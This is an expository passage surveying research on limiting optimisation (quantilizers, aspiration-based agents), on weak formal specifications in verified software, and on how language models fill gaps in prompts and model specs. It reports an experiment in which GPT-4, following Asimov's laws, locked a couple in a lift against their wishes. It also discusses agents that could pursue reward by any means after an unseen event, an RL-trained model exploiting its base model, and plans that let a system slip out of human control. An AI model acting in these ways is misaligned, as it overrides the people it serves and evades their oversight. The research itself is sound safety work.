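The limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to a single draw. Suppose the trading system makes 1,000 separate choices, each with the same base rate of one in a million. The traders would cause a crash in about 0.1% of such runs, and the quantilizer could cause a crash in up to nearly 10% of them. With 10,000 choices, the quantilizer's maximum crash risk rises to about 63%. It is still at most about 100 times as likely as the traders to cause a crash, but this no longer keeps the total risk low.

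A quantilizer can increase the probability of a harm much more when the harm takes several steps. Suppose a crash happens only if three particular trades follow one another, and people make each trade 1% of the time, independently. The sequence then has a base rate of one in a million. If each trade is the highest-scoring 1% of options at its step, a quantilizer with q = 1% is certain to make all three. In general, n successive draws can multiply the probability of a sequence by up to (1/q)ⁿ, which in this example is 100³, or a million. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

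One remedy is to draw a whole plan at once, so that the factor of 100 applies only once. This also gives up most of the gain in score, because it selects one plan in a hundred, whereas choosing from the top 1% three times selects about one sequence in a million. There may also be too many plans to rank one by one, since ten options at each of 20 steps make 10²⁰ plans.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* shows that ranking every possible output may be unnecessary. It adapts quantilizing to a Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action earns a reward and changes the state of the world. The unknown harm is a penalty hidden in the reward. An algorithm can then compute the best policy in polynomial time, so the problem is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. But the penalty can represent the three-trade crash only if the state records the earlier trades.

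### Satisficing and aspirations

Satisficing means accepting any output that is good enough, such as any plan with an expected profit of at least €10,000. This specification is weak and leaves open how to choose among those outputs. The most extreme plan is also good enough, so a satisficer may choose it. It may also build a maximiser and hand over the task, since that is an effective way to meet the threshold. MIRI describes quantilizing as a formal version of satisficing, but quantilizing adds a rule for choosing among the good-enough outputs. A quantilizer will seldom delegate to a maximiser if delegation is rare in the base distribution. It was easier to assume such rarity in 2015 than it is now, when people routinely hand tasks to AI agents.

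*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent design with no score to maximise. The user gives the agent an aspiration, which is a set of acceptable values for the expected totals of one or more quantities. In one example, a shopper wants ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each.

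The agent first uses a model of its environment to estimate which totals it can achieve from each state. At each step it can consider any action, as long as it can compensate for the effect on the expected total. Suppose the target is 10 apples and a freely chosen action could lead to at most 8. The agent finds a second action that could lead to 14. It takes the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, which gives an expected total of 10. Then it sets a new target for whichever state it reaches and repeats the process.

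Dima and colleagues prove that this procedure fulfils any achievable aspiration, provided the model of the environment is correct, the environment is finite and no state recurs. The computation per step remains manageable as the number of quantities grows. They could not prove a limit on the computation needed for one preparatory stage, in which the agent finds a set of reference policies to steer between, but their tests on random environments suggest it grows only in proportion to the number of quantities. Preliminary experiments with a single quantity suggest agents could also learn these policies by trial and error.

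A system can meet its target on average and still produce unacceptable results. For example, a heating system with an average target of 20°C could heat a room to 40°C half the time and let it fall to 0°C the other half. Dima and colleagues suggest using the agent's remaining freedom to prefer actions that make the total less variable, or that leave the agent less able to disorder its surroundings. They advise against minimising any of these measures outright, because each would then become another objective to over-optimise. Instead, they suggest that the agent choose at random, with a higher probability for actions that look safer. They consider the randomness itself a useful precaution, since a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

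Their guarantee covers only harms that someone has thought to specify, for example by including the condition "the probability of a fire is below 1%" in an aspiration. Taylor's bound also covers harms that nobody has listed, as long as the base distribution rarely produces them.

### When harmful outputs are common

The bound is a multiple of the base distribution's expected harm, so the base distribution must be safe. In practice it is likely to be a model trained to imitate people, and a good imitation can still be unsafe. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for a method closely related to quantilizing. When developers train a language model to earn rewards, they often penalise it for diverging from a base model that only predicts text. The penalty measures how much evidence an observer would get, on average, that the trained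 model rather than the base model was choosing the actions.

Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computable explanation of its data and gives shorter explanations more weight. One explanation is that people will go on behaving as they have. Another is that they will do so until some new event happens and then pursue reward by any means. Until the event happens, both fit the data equally well. If the second takes 20 more bits to describe, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the weight of the first. An agent could then pursue reward by any means once the event happened, and its total divergence from the imitator would be about 20 bits however long it ran. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

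A quantilizer can exploit the same uncertainty. Suppose people would never take some destructive action, but in an unfamiliar situation the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 1% could take that action 1 time in 10.

Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model, Mixtral, in this way. They found that it exploited the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviours, a result they call bad but not catastrophic. To avoid this problem, they propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain. This works in theory, but they had no practical version to test.

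Even a perfect imitation of careful people offers little protection if the goal is too ambitious. A shop that wants 5% more sales next year has thousands of ordinary plans to choose from, but if it wants every sale in the country, nearly all the plans that would work involve fraud or force. The bound also weakens as the goal becomes more ambitious. To achieve something that people's plans would achieve only one time in a million, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million, and it may then be certain to choose a harmful plan that people would choose only one time in a million. *When to use quantilization* recommends the method only for tasks where doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator is enough, and leaves open whether any important real tasks are like this.

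*How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024) proposes a way to get satisfactory answers from a powerful system that might have its own aims. The method relies on dangerous outputs being rare. In the discussion of the post, Fischer accepted that it works only for goals where most satisfactory plans avoid dangerous intermediate steps, such as releasing the system from human control. He considers this a limitation of every approach that optimises less than fully.

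The writer Gwern objected that outputs can also be dangerous because of what they omit, and that such outputs are common. In his example, researchers ask for a plan to cure cancer and get a long list of computing jobs. They generate dozens of versions and find nothing suspicious, but none sets a password on the databases, and outsiders copy the system within hours. Security takes deliberate work, so most plans that don't mention it are insecure. If nine in ten satisfactory plans have the flaw, a random pick has it 90% of the time, and drawing again hardly helps. For a quantilizer, the bound on harm is uninformative once the base rate of harm reaches q.

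A slight preference for harm also has more effect when flaws are common. Suppose a system chooses between two plans drawn at random from the satisfactory ones. If half of all satisfactory plans are insecure, at least one of the two will be insecure 75% of the time. If only one in a million is insecure, this will happen about twice in a million draws.

Fischer replied that a missing password is an ordinary security problem, and that defending against accidents and human intruders should be much easier than defending against a superintelligence. Researchers could, for example, keep the system off the internet. Gwern answered that people had connected language models to the internet anyway. Fischer is right that people can fix an omission they have noticed by adding a condition to the specification, but random choice doesn't help with omissions nobody has noticed. Another commenter gave the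 example of handing James Watt a nuclear power plant without telling him about radioactivity. The plant could meet every condition Watt knew to write down.

The objection is weaker against a quantilizer whose base distribution comes from competent people, because they take many precautions that no specification mentions. If engineers leave out the password in 1 project in 50, a quantilizer with q = 10% leaves it out in at most 1 in 5. That limit is still ten times the engineers' rate, and the 1 in 50 figure is known only for the kinds of project they have done before.

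## Testing whether a formal specification fixes one output

If a specification is formal, a computer can search for unnoticed omissions or prove that the specification allows only one output. Ordinary verification does neither. A verifier such as Dafny's tries to prove that a program's output M(x) satisfies Q(x, M(x)) for every valid input x. A successful proof shows that M(x) belongs to the admitted set A(x), but A(x) may have other members, and a program that returned one of those could also be verified.

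### Verified programs and missing requirements

In *IronFleet*, Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues set out to build practical distributed systems and prove them correct. One was a server program that keeps identical copies of an application on several machines. Networks lose and duplicate messages, and a client that gets no reply resends its request, so the server has to recognise repeats. If a client asks a counter to add 1 and the request arrives twice, the counter should go up by 1, not 2. IronFleet's server did recognise repeats, but its specification did not require it to.

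Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, disabled this part of the server by changing seven lines of code, and the program still passed verification. They also combined the server's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single operation could leave the counter in any state.

IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and that the application running on the server could filter out repeated requests, and they added a comment to the code saying so. Fonseca and colleagues still regard it as a bug, because applications generally expect such a server to carry out each request exactly once. Both sides agreed on which behaviours the specification allowed but disagreed about whether the differences mattered, which no proof about the specification could have settled.

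Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified systems and found 16 bugs, two of them in specifications. The second specification bug was in a check meant to confirm that a photo was visible to anyone who could see the post announcing it. The check tested the post again instead of the photo, so it could never fail. In more than eight months of searching, the researchers found no mistakes in how the systems carried out their protocols, which are hard to get right. Verification had worked well for what the specifications covered.

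*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports ten specification bugs in six verified systems, with at least one in each. In an encryption library from Amazon Web Services, the specification for encrypting a message allowed a program that returned a single zero byte whatever the message was. The library's code appeared correct, but a later edit could have broken the encryption without the verifier detecting it. A file server's specification allowed a program that always returned an error for certain requests.

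A simple check that requires no proof and no working program found half of the ten bugs. It flags a specification if the conditions on the output don't mention the input, or don't mention some part of the output. For example, it would flag "in ascending order" as a specification of sorting, because that condition doesn't mention the list to be sorted. Most flags are only hints, and a person still has to decide whether the missing condition matters.

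One of the ten bugs was an overly strict specification. It was for QBFT, a protocol that lets the computers in a blockchain network agree on the next block even if some are malicious. The specification included a model of what the malicious computers could do. The model didn't let them copy certain signatures from messages they had received, though real attackers could. Another error let them use honest computers' signatures that they had never received. The two errors hid each other, and the proof of safety succeeded. When Goldweber and colleagues corrected only the first, the proof failed.

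### Certificates of strength and weakness

The certificates that Silva and colleagues attach to specifications show whether more than one output is possible. To prove that a specification is strong, their tool, DafnyCert, generates a short program called a harness. The harness takes two copies of a valid input, runs the method (Dafny's term for a procedure) on each, and asserts that the two results are equal.

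For a program that always gives the same answer to the same input, this claim may look trivial. But when Dafny reasons about a call to a method, it uses only the method's specification and ignores its code. All it knows about the two results y and y′ is that both are acceptable. It can therefore verify the harness only if, for every x, y and y′,

P(x) ∧ Q(x, y) ∧ Q(x, y′) ⇒ y = y′.

So A(x) has at most one member for every valid input. Dafny also verifies the method itself, so A(x) contains the method's own output and therefore has exactly one member.

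The proof would also succeed if no input were valid. To guard against this, DafnyCert adds a false claim to the end of the harness. If Dafny proves it, the assumptions must contradict each other, and DafnyCert rejects the certificate. Some vacuous specifications could still pass, because Dafny does not find every proof that exists.

Dafny sometimes needs hints for the harness too. One method returns the sums of neighbouring numbers in a list, so 3, 1, 4 gives 4, 5. Its specification fixes the length of the result and the value of each element, which leaves only one possible output. Dafny did not automatically prove that two lists are equal if they have the same length and the same element at each position, so the certificate has to state that step. The certificate may include such hints as long as Dafny can prove them.

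When the harness fails, either the specification is weak or Dafny has missed a proof. DafnyCert then looks for a second program that verifies against the same specification but gives a different output for some valid input.

One benchmark method takes the heights of a ladder's rungs and the longest allowed step, and calculates how many rungs someone must add so that no step is longer than that. Its specification requires only that the result is not negative. DafnyCert replaced the method's body with an instruction to return 0, and the new program passed verification. It then ran both programs on a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a longest step of 1. The original returned 462, which is correct because the ladder needs a rung at every height from 1 to 462. The replacement returned 0. Both outputs satisfy the specification, so the specification is weak, although the benchmark had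 labelled it strong.

To find rivals, DafnyCert draws up to 200 valid inputs and records the original method's outputs. It then creates altered programs, called mutants, by making small changes to the code, such as adding 1 to an expression or swapping the first two elements of a list. Dafny tries to verify each mutant against the unchanged specification. A mutant that verifies is a rival only if its outputs can differ from the original's, so DafnyCert runs it on the recorded inputs and looks for a different output.

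Finding valid inputs can be difficult. The rung heights must be positive and strictly ascending, and a random list of numbers seldom meets both conditions. DafnyCert therefore reads the precondition and builds inputs to fit it. Without this step, it would have found no valid input for 346 of the methods it can test.

The crudest mutants replaced the whole program with default outputs such as 0. In a sample containing 431 weak specifications, these mutants alone exposed 69% of them by showing that each accepted a program that ignored its input.

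A certificate can be checked without trusting the person or program that wrote it. A validator confirms that the original method and specification are unchanged and that the certificate adds no unproved assumptions, and Dafny checks the proof. Silva and colleagues could therefore use an AI coding agent on methods where DafnyCert's own search had failed. Of the 340 certificates needed, they wrote four by hand and the agent wrote 336, revising its drafts when the validator rejected them. The agent's work cost about $90.

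### Results on two benchmarks

Silva and colleagues applied this procedure to 3,910 verified methods from two collections of programming problems. DafnyCert certified 3,570 of them (91.3%) automatically. The other 340 also have certificates, so every method has a proven label.

| Benchmark | Methods | Strong | Weak | Labels that disagree with the benchmark's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriEquivBench | 3,692 | 420 | 3,272 | 618 (16.7%) |
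| Dafny-Synthesis | 218 | 167 | 51 | 20 (9.2%) |
| Both | 3,910 | 587 | 3,323 | 638 (16.3%) |

The overall share of weak specifications, 85%, does not estimate how often people or models write weak specifications by accident. VeriEquivBench used a language model to write one strong and one deliberately weak specification of each problem, and required only the code with the weak specification to verify. DafnyCert can use only methods that verify, which probably removed many more of the strong specifications. Among the files with a single method, 1,175 were labelled weak and 359 strong. In Dafny-Synthesis, where nobody asked for weak specifications, 23% were weak.

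Of the 359 specifications labelled strong in VeriEquivBench's single-method files, 252 (70%) turned out to be weak. The labels recorded what the model had been asked to write, and nobody had checked whether it succeeded. The model also sometimes wrote strong specifications when asked for weak ones. Silva and colleagues inspected ten specifications that were labelled weak but certified strong, and all ten matched the task description. In five of these cases, the counterpart labelled strong placed no condition on the output.

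In Dafny-Synthesis, human annotators judged whether each specification captured the intended behaviour. They labelled 185 specifications strong, but 19 of these (about one in ten) were weak. They made few mistakes in the other direction. DafnyCert certified as strong only one specification that they had labelled weak, and that specification allowed a single output, but not the one the task described. These methods are short and self-contained, so missing conditions are probably harder to spot in the specification of a large system.

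DafnyCert handles only deterministic methods, which always return the same output for the same input. If a method made random choices, one program might return two different outputs, so finding them would not show that a different program also satisfies the specification. Calling the specification weak because it allows several outputs would also mean less. A program that shuffles five cards should be able to return any of 120 orders, so allowing them all is not a flaw in its specification. The quality of a shuffle depends on how often each order comes up, which a condition on single outputs cannot express.

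### Scoring a specification by the errors it rejects

A certificate of weakness does not show how weak a specification is. A specification that required the ladder method to return a number within one of the correct answer would still be weak, but it would be far more useful than one that only required the number not to be negative. Several less demanding methods give a score instead of a yes-or-no result.

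The mutation score is the share of a program's mutants that fail to verify. A high score suggests that the specification leaves the program little room to change. Silva and colleagues calculated it for 324 methods that DafnyCert could not certify automatically, and predicted that a specification was strong only if every mutant failed. These predictions were barely better than chance. Of the 72 specifications that were actually strong, 61 missed a perfect score because some mutants computed the same thing as the original and so correctly verified. Of the 252 weak ones, 21 got a perfect score because none of the mutants produced another output that the specification allowed. Accepting scores of 83% or more would have worked much better, but Silva and colleagues needed the true labels to find that threshold. The score may do better on ordinary specifications, because these methods were the hard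 cases left over from the automatic search.

Goldweber and colleagues mutate the specification instead, making it slightly stricter and checking whether the original program still verifies. If it does, the program does more than its specification requires, and the difference between the two versions points to the missing condition. Across all the specifications they tested, the program still verified after 61 such changes. They judged 13 of these to be false alarms because the looseness was intended.

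Tests, when available, can filter out mutants that behave like the original. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026) kept only mutants that passed at least one test and failed at least one. They asked three older open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to insert checks into correct programs. The models' checks scored only 17% to 26% on rejecting the mutants. A typical weak check tested whether a list had at least zero elements, which is true of every list.

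In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar score to train models to write better specifications. They run a program on some inputs, replace the outputs with wrong ones, and measure what fraction of these wrong input-output pairs a specification rejects. Their example is a method that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. In one set of wrong pairs, the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] is paired with 14, 100 and 3, and the empty list with 99.

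Suppose a specification requires, for non-empty lists, only that the result is at least as large as every element. Of the four wrong outputs, it rejects only the 3, so it scores 1/4. Adding the condition that the result must be in the list also excludes 14 and 100, which raises the score to 3/4. The remaining wrong output is still accepted because neither condition covers the empty list. If a model writes the specification, verification alone does not favour the second version, because the program satisfies both.

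During training, a specification that verifies earns half of the maximum reward, plus the other half multiplied by its score, so the two specifications earn 0.625 and 0.875. After this training, a model with 7 billion parameters rejected 24% of wrong pairs on a separate set of 232 programs, up from 18%. GPT-5.1, a much larger but now outdated model, rejected about 20%.

The requirement to verify was essential. When Huang and colleagues removed it from the reward for a smaller model, the share of wrong pairs the model rejected rose from 22% to 29%, but it produced fewer verifiable specifications than before training. A specification that excludes nearly every output easily rejects wrong ones, but it also rejects the program's own outputs.

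These scores also depend heavily on which wrong outputs are tested. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the weaker specification above admits every number from 5 upwards. Testing ten more wrong answers above 5 would lower its score from 1/4 to 1/14, and testing ten more below 5 instead would raise it to 11/14. A score of 1/4 therefore does not mean that a specification excludes a quarter of all wrong outputs.

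Huang and colleagues call their score "completeness", a word that papers in this area use in opposite ways. In their usage, a specification is sound if it admits everything the program does, and complete if it admits nothing else. Silva and colleagues use "incompleteness" for the failure of Dafny's solver to prove some true claims. In that second usage, a checker is sound if it accepts only what is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. If a specification is treated as a checker of outputs, one that admits wrong outputs is incomplete in the first usage but unsound in the second. It is clearer to call a specification too weak if it admits unacceptable outputs and too strict if it rejects acceptable ones.

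### Counting the outputs exactly

Model counting measures how much freedom a specification leaves, without relying on a sample of errors. In logic, a model is an assignment of values that makes a formula true, and a model counter computes how many models a formula has. If the input x is fixed and the formula expresses Q in terms of the output's bits, each model is an output that satisfies Q, so the number of models is the size of A(x). The base-2 logarithm of that number is the freedom for that input, in bits.

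The ladder specification allows infinitely many outputs because Dafny's integers have no upper limit. If the result were a 32-bit integer instead, requiring it to be non-negative would leave 2³¹ possible outputs, or 31 of the 32 bits of freedom. Requiring it to be within one of the correct answer would leave three, or about 1.6 bits. Counting outputs distinguishes these two specifications, whereas a certificate gives both the same label.

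Exact counting is usually much harder than showing that a specification is weak. Two satisfying outputs are enough to prove weakness, but a count has to account for all 2ⁿ candidates when the output has n bits. Exact counting is #P-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

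Counting the acceptable outputs can be hard even when finding one is easy. Suppose a specification lists 50 alternatives, each of which fixes some of the output bits, and an output has to match at least one alternative. A program can satisfy the specification by picking any alternative and filling in the remaining bits at will. But an output may match several alternatives, so adding up the number of outputs that match each one can count some outputs more than once. The textbook correction considers every combination of alternatives, of which there are 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion.

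An approximate count is often good enough, and a program can get one by adding random conditions. To make a condition, it tosses a coin for each output bit to decide whether to include it, then picks even or odd at random and requires the number of 1s among the included bits to match. Each condition halves the number of admitted outputs on average. Five conditions would cut the 220 lists of three digits in ascending order to about seven, which is few enough to list. Multiplying 7 by 2⁵ gives an estimate of 224. A single estimate can be far off, so the program repeats the process with new conditions and takes the median.

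Each of these counts covers only one input. A specification might allow a single output for almost every input and millions for a few, and counts for a handful of typical inputs could miss those few. The harness in DafnyCert covers every valid input at once, which is a considerable advantage when the aim is to show that the specification allows only one output for each input.

Engineers often use temporal logic, which expresses conditions on what happens over time, to specify systems that run indefinitely. For example, a controller might receive requests and be able to issue a grant at each step, with the condition "every request gets a grant at the same step or the next one". If no requests arrive for ten steps, all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of grants are acceptable. If a request arrives at every step, the controller must never go two steps in a row without a grant, which leaves 144 sequences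 if the request at the last step may still be unanswered. In this second case, the number of acceptable sequences grows by a factor of about 1.62 with each further step, so the specification leaves about 0.69 bits of freedom per step however long the system runs.

This count is easy because it requires tracking only whether a request is waiting. More complicated conditions require tracking more of the past, and the number of situations to track can grow exponentially with the length of the specification.

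Counting controllers gives much larger numbers than counting sequences. A controller must respond to any pattern of requests and choose each output without knowing later requests. Over four steps with a request at each, only eight sequences of grants are acceptable. But of the about 1.07 billion possible four-step controllers, 54,476,800 satisfy the same condition.

Conditions with no deadline need a different kind of count. If the specification requires only that every request eventually gets a grant, no finite sequence can violate it, because the grant may still come later. All 1,024 ten-step sequences therefore remain admissible, even if a request arrives at every step. One solution is to count patterns that the controller repeats forever. The condition then excludes only one of the 1,024 ten-step patterns, the one with no grants.

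## What language models do with incomplete instructions

The methods for counting outputs need a condition written in a formal language, but most instructions to language models are ordinary sentences. Suppose a company tells its travel assistant to be friendly, ask about unclear preferences and avoid handling bookings. A customer then asks for a seven-day trip to China in July. The instructions leave open whether the answer should warn about the weather, ask a follow-up question or mention visas, which may matter a great deal to a customer who needs one.

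When an instruction is incomplete, a language model fills the gaps from its training. It produces an answer one piece at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Training on human writing, and later on graded answers, shapes those probabilities. If graders tended to prefer answers that open with a summary, the model will often open with one even when the instruction doesn't ask for it. Many of these habits are good guesses about what people want, but the person writing the instruction can't easily tell which habits a model has.

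### Requirements that nobody stated

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt omits. They tested models on giving travel advice, explaining code and writing product descriptions. For each task, they collected 20 plausible requirements that at least one of three people considered important, drawing on published prompts, a language model's suggestions and mistakes in trial outputs. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, in rotation, so every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. A script or a second language model checked whether the answers met each requirement. In a sample, the second model's verdicts matched people's in 95.6% of cases.

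In tests of three models, the models met requirements less often when the prompt omitted them, by 22.6% on average. Even so, in 41.1% of cases a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The models were best at guessing requirements about format, such as putting a summary at the beginning, and reached that standard for 70.7% of them. They reached it for 22.9% of requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning about the weather. Developers did not seem to know which requirements they needed to state, since the models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from published prompts without being told.

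A model's habits can also change when its developer updates it. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. When the prompt left out a requirement, the rate at which the model met it fell by more than 20% between versions in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the share for stated requirements. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May 2024 version to produce text that readers could skim, although the prompts allowed the same answers for both.

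Stating every requirement is only a partial remedy, because models meet each one less often when a prompt contains many. When a prompt contained a single requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time on average. When it contained 19, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3, a smaller model. Because these rates are per requirement, the effect on whole answers is larger. If a model met each of 19 requirements independently, about 78% of its answers would meet them all at a rate of 98.7% per requirement, but fewer than 5% would at 85.0%.

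Some requirements conflicted, such as making a product description easier to skim and following other rules about its format. But the models also met many requirements less often when there was no obvious conflict. GPT-4o became 81.3% less likely to use analogies and examples, and Llama 3.3 became 63.9% less likely to mention transport options. Yang and colleagues attribute these cases to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once. They got better results with a program that searched for the best subset of requirements to state and left the rest to the models' default behaviour. It raised Llama 3.3's average accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

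The models in this study are old, and current ones probably handle long lists better. The instability may be harder to remove, since a developer who retrains a model has little reason to preserve behaviour that nobody asked for.

### Samples that agree with each other

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that when a description of a program has two readings, repeated samples from a model often don't include both. Several tools for detecting unclear descriptions rely on differences between such samples, so they can miss an omission.

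The main example comes from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. The task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. For the list 3, 7.5, "apple", the answer could be 7.5, the largest number, or 3, the largest whole number. It could even be "apple" if the program compares everything as text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that return the largest number, but the exercise's tests require the largest whole number. The model's repeated answers gave no sign that the task could be read another way.

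Richter and Papadakis use the term semantic collapse for cases where all the programs a model writes from a description give the same outputs on every test input. They tested three models on 378 MBPP exercises in three altered versions, whose descriptions were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. With ten programs per description, 50.3% to 73.0% of the exercises collapsed, depending on the model and the version. With 25 programs, the range was 23.8% to 61.6%.

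The altered descriptions produced more varied programs on average, so disagreement among samples is a useful warning. Agreement is much less informative, because samples can collapse to a shared program that isn't the intended one. Anyone who doesn't already know the intended behaviour can't distinguish this harmful collapse from harmless collapse to the intended program. Harmful collapse affected 10% to 11% of the original MBPP exercises and 23% to 55% of the altered ones.

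Some of these failures are not model errors, because Richter and Papadakis define the intended program by the original exercise. A model could resolve a contradictory description sensibly and still count as wrong. Harmful collapse can also be an ordinary mistake rather than an effect of incomplete instructions. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems, it affected 18% to 32% of the original tasks, and making the descriptions less specific hardly changed the rate.

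Ten agreeing samples are also weak evidence about what the model itself might do next. Suppose it follows its main reading with probability 1 − ε and other readings with a combined probability of ε. All ten samples follow the main reading with probability

(1 − ε)¹⁰.

If the alternatives have a combined probability of 0.26, the chance that ten samples include none of them is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. Ten agreeing samples therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only alternatives with a combined probability of more than about 26%. Richter and Papadakis give a general formula. Ruling out alternatives with a combined probability above ε, with a chance δ of being wrong, takes log δ / log(1 − ε) samples, rounded up.

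| Agreeing samples | Combined probability of other readings that 95% confidence leaves possible | Chance of missing a reading with 10% probability | Cost for 378 exercises with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | up to 45% | 59% | $6.52 |
| 10 | up to 26% | 35% | $13.04 |
| 25 | up to 11% | 7% | $32.60 |
| 300 | up to 1% | practically nil | about $391 |

Making the sampling more random reduces harmful collapse a little. When Richter and Papadakis raised the temperature, which controls this randomness, from 0.2 to 1.0, harmful collapse in GPT-4.1-mini on the original MBPP exercises fell from 15.1% to 10.3%. The result also depends on the test inputs. If every test list contained only whole numbers, programs for "largest number" and "largest whole number" would always return the same outputs.

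More samples can reveal only readings that the model sometimes follows. If it never writes a program for the largest whole number, more sampling will not show that the description allows such a program. Agreement among samples therefore measures how consistently the model chooses one reading, and the description may still allow others.

### The documents that govern models

Developers also write specifications for their models' general behaviour. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Developers can use these documents directly in training, for example by having a model judge which of two answers better fits a principle and then training on its judgments. If a principle has several readings, the training signal depends partly on which reading the judging model tends to choose.

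He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, compare this process to a legal system without courts of appeal. They gave GPT-4 Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and asked it to operate a lift during a strict lockdown for a deadly virus. The first law forbids a robot from injuring people or letting them come to harm through inaction. When a couple insisted on going to the lobby, GPT-4 decided to lock them in the lift for their own safety. It would have taken them to the lobby under a narrower reading of "harm".

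To measure how common such differences are, He and colleagues turned 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution into rules. Five open models judged whether the answers in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The figure was more than 85% for the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". It is hard to tell, for instance, whether a plain answer about a spreadsheet indicates such a desire.

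Part of this disagreement may be ordinary error. Even if a rule were perfectly clear, five judges who each independently made a mistake 13% of the time would disagree in half of the conversations. To disagree in 85% of them, each judge would have to be wrong about a third of the time, so vagueness is a more likely explanation for the worst rules.

He et al. tried two remedies borrowed from law. The first was to tell all the judges to interpret a rule in the same way, for example by its literal text or by its purpose. They tested 12 such strategies on the five most contested rules, using entropy to measure disagreement. Entropy is 0 bits if all five judges agree, 0.72 if they split four to one and 0.97 if three to two. Average entropy was at or near its highest when the judges had no strategy, though for some rules only a few strategies lowered it. The second remedy, having a model rewrite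 a rule repeatedly until simulated interpreters disagreed less about it, also made judgements more consistent.

Consistent judges can still be wrong. If developers meant "harm" to include reputational damage, telling every judge to read the word narrowly would make them agree on the wrong reading. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) warns that judge models from the same family share biases, so their agreement does not show that a document is unambiguous. It recommends using models from different companies and using their disagreements to identify passages that need rewriting.

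In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a punchy paragraph for a board meeting claiming that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models answered each request. Another model rated how far each answer favoured or opposed each value on a scale from 0 to 6, and the researchers used the standard deviation of the ratings to measure disagreement. Over 70,000 of the more than 300,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

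Three models then judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. In a random sample of requests, the judges found a problem, by majority verdict, with all five answers 1.1% of the time. This rose to 5.1% among requests on which the five models disagreed strongly. If five very different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer could satisfy them, which would make the specification infeasible for that request.

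Other requests also showed that the specification was weak. When a user in danger asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some also suggested safer ways to protect oneself, while others only refused. The judges passed all of these answers, although a frightened user would find some far more useful than others.

The percentages depend heavily on who interprets the Model Spec. The three judges' verdicts had a kappa of 0.42, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Among the requests with the most disagreement, all five answers failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, and 49.4% of the time when any one judge's objection was enough. Zhang and colleagues checked examples and concluded that most of the judges' disagreements came from different interpretations, not oversights.

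Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* that disagreement between models is only indirect evidence about a document. Models may differ because of their training or abilities, or because their developer used different versions of the document. If they all resolve a contradiction in the same way, comparing them will not reveal it. Richter and Papadakis found the same weakness in comparing samples.

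Xie and colleagues therefore examined the text itself. They divided the August 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec into 405 rules, each with a condition and a required behaviour. Two rules are inconsistent if some situation triggers both and no response can satisfy both. Rules with higher authority override those with lower authority, so they compared only rules at the same level. They sorted related rules into 32 groups and gave each group to Claude Opus 5. To report an inconsistency, the model had to describe a specific situation, explain why no response would satisfy both rules and show that nothing else in the document resolved the conflict.

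This produced 13 candidate inconsistencies, and two reviewers confirmed five of them. When Xie and colleagues asked the same model for inconsistencies without requiring this argument, it reported 221, and the reviewers confirmed only three. In most of the others, an exception or an example elsewhere in the document resolved the apparent conflict.

In one confirmed case, a developer asks only for a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", and another program will read the output. One rule requires the assistant to translate without comment in such cases, and another requires it to point out false premises. The assistant has to produce something, even if only a refusal, so its habits determine which rule it breaks. Those habits therefore have as much influence when no output satisfies the specification as when many do.

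Another of the five cases is less convincing. A mother describes behaviour that puts her child at risk, then asks the assistant to tell her she is not a bad mother. Under one rule, the assistant "may" follow norms of politeness, and another rule forbids flattery. The first rule does not require the assistant to reassure her, so an answer that avoids flattery would satisfy both.

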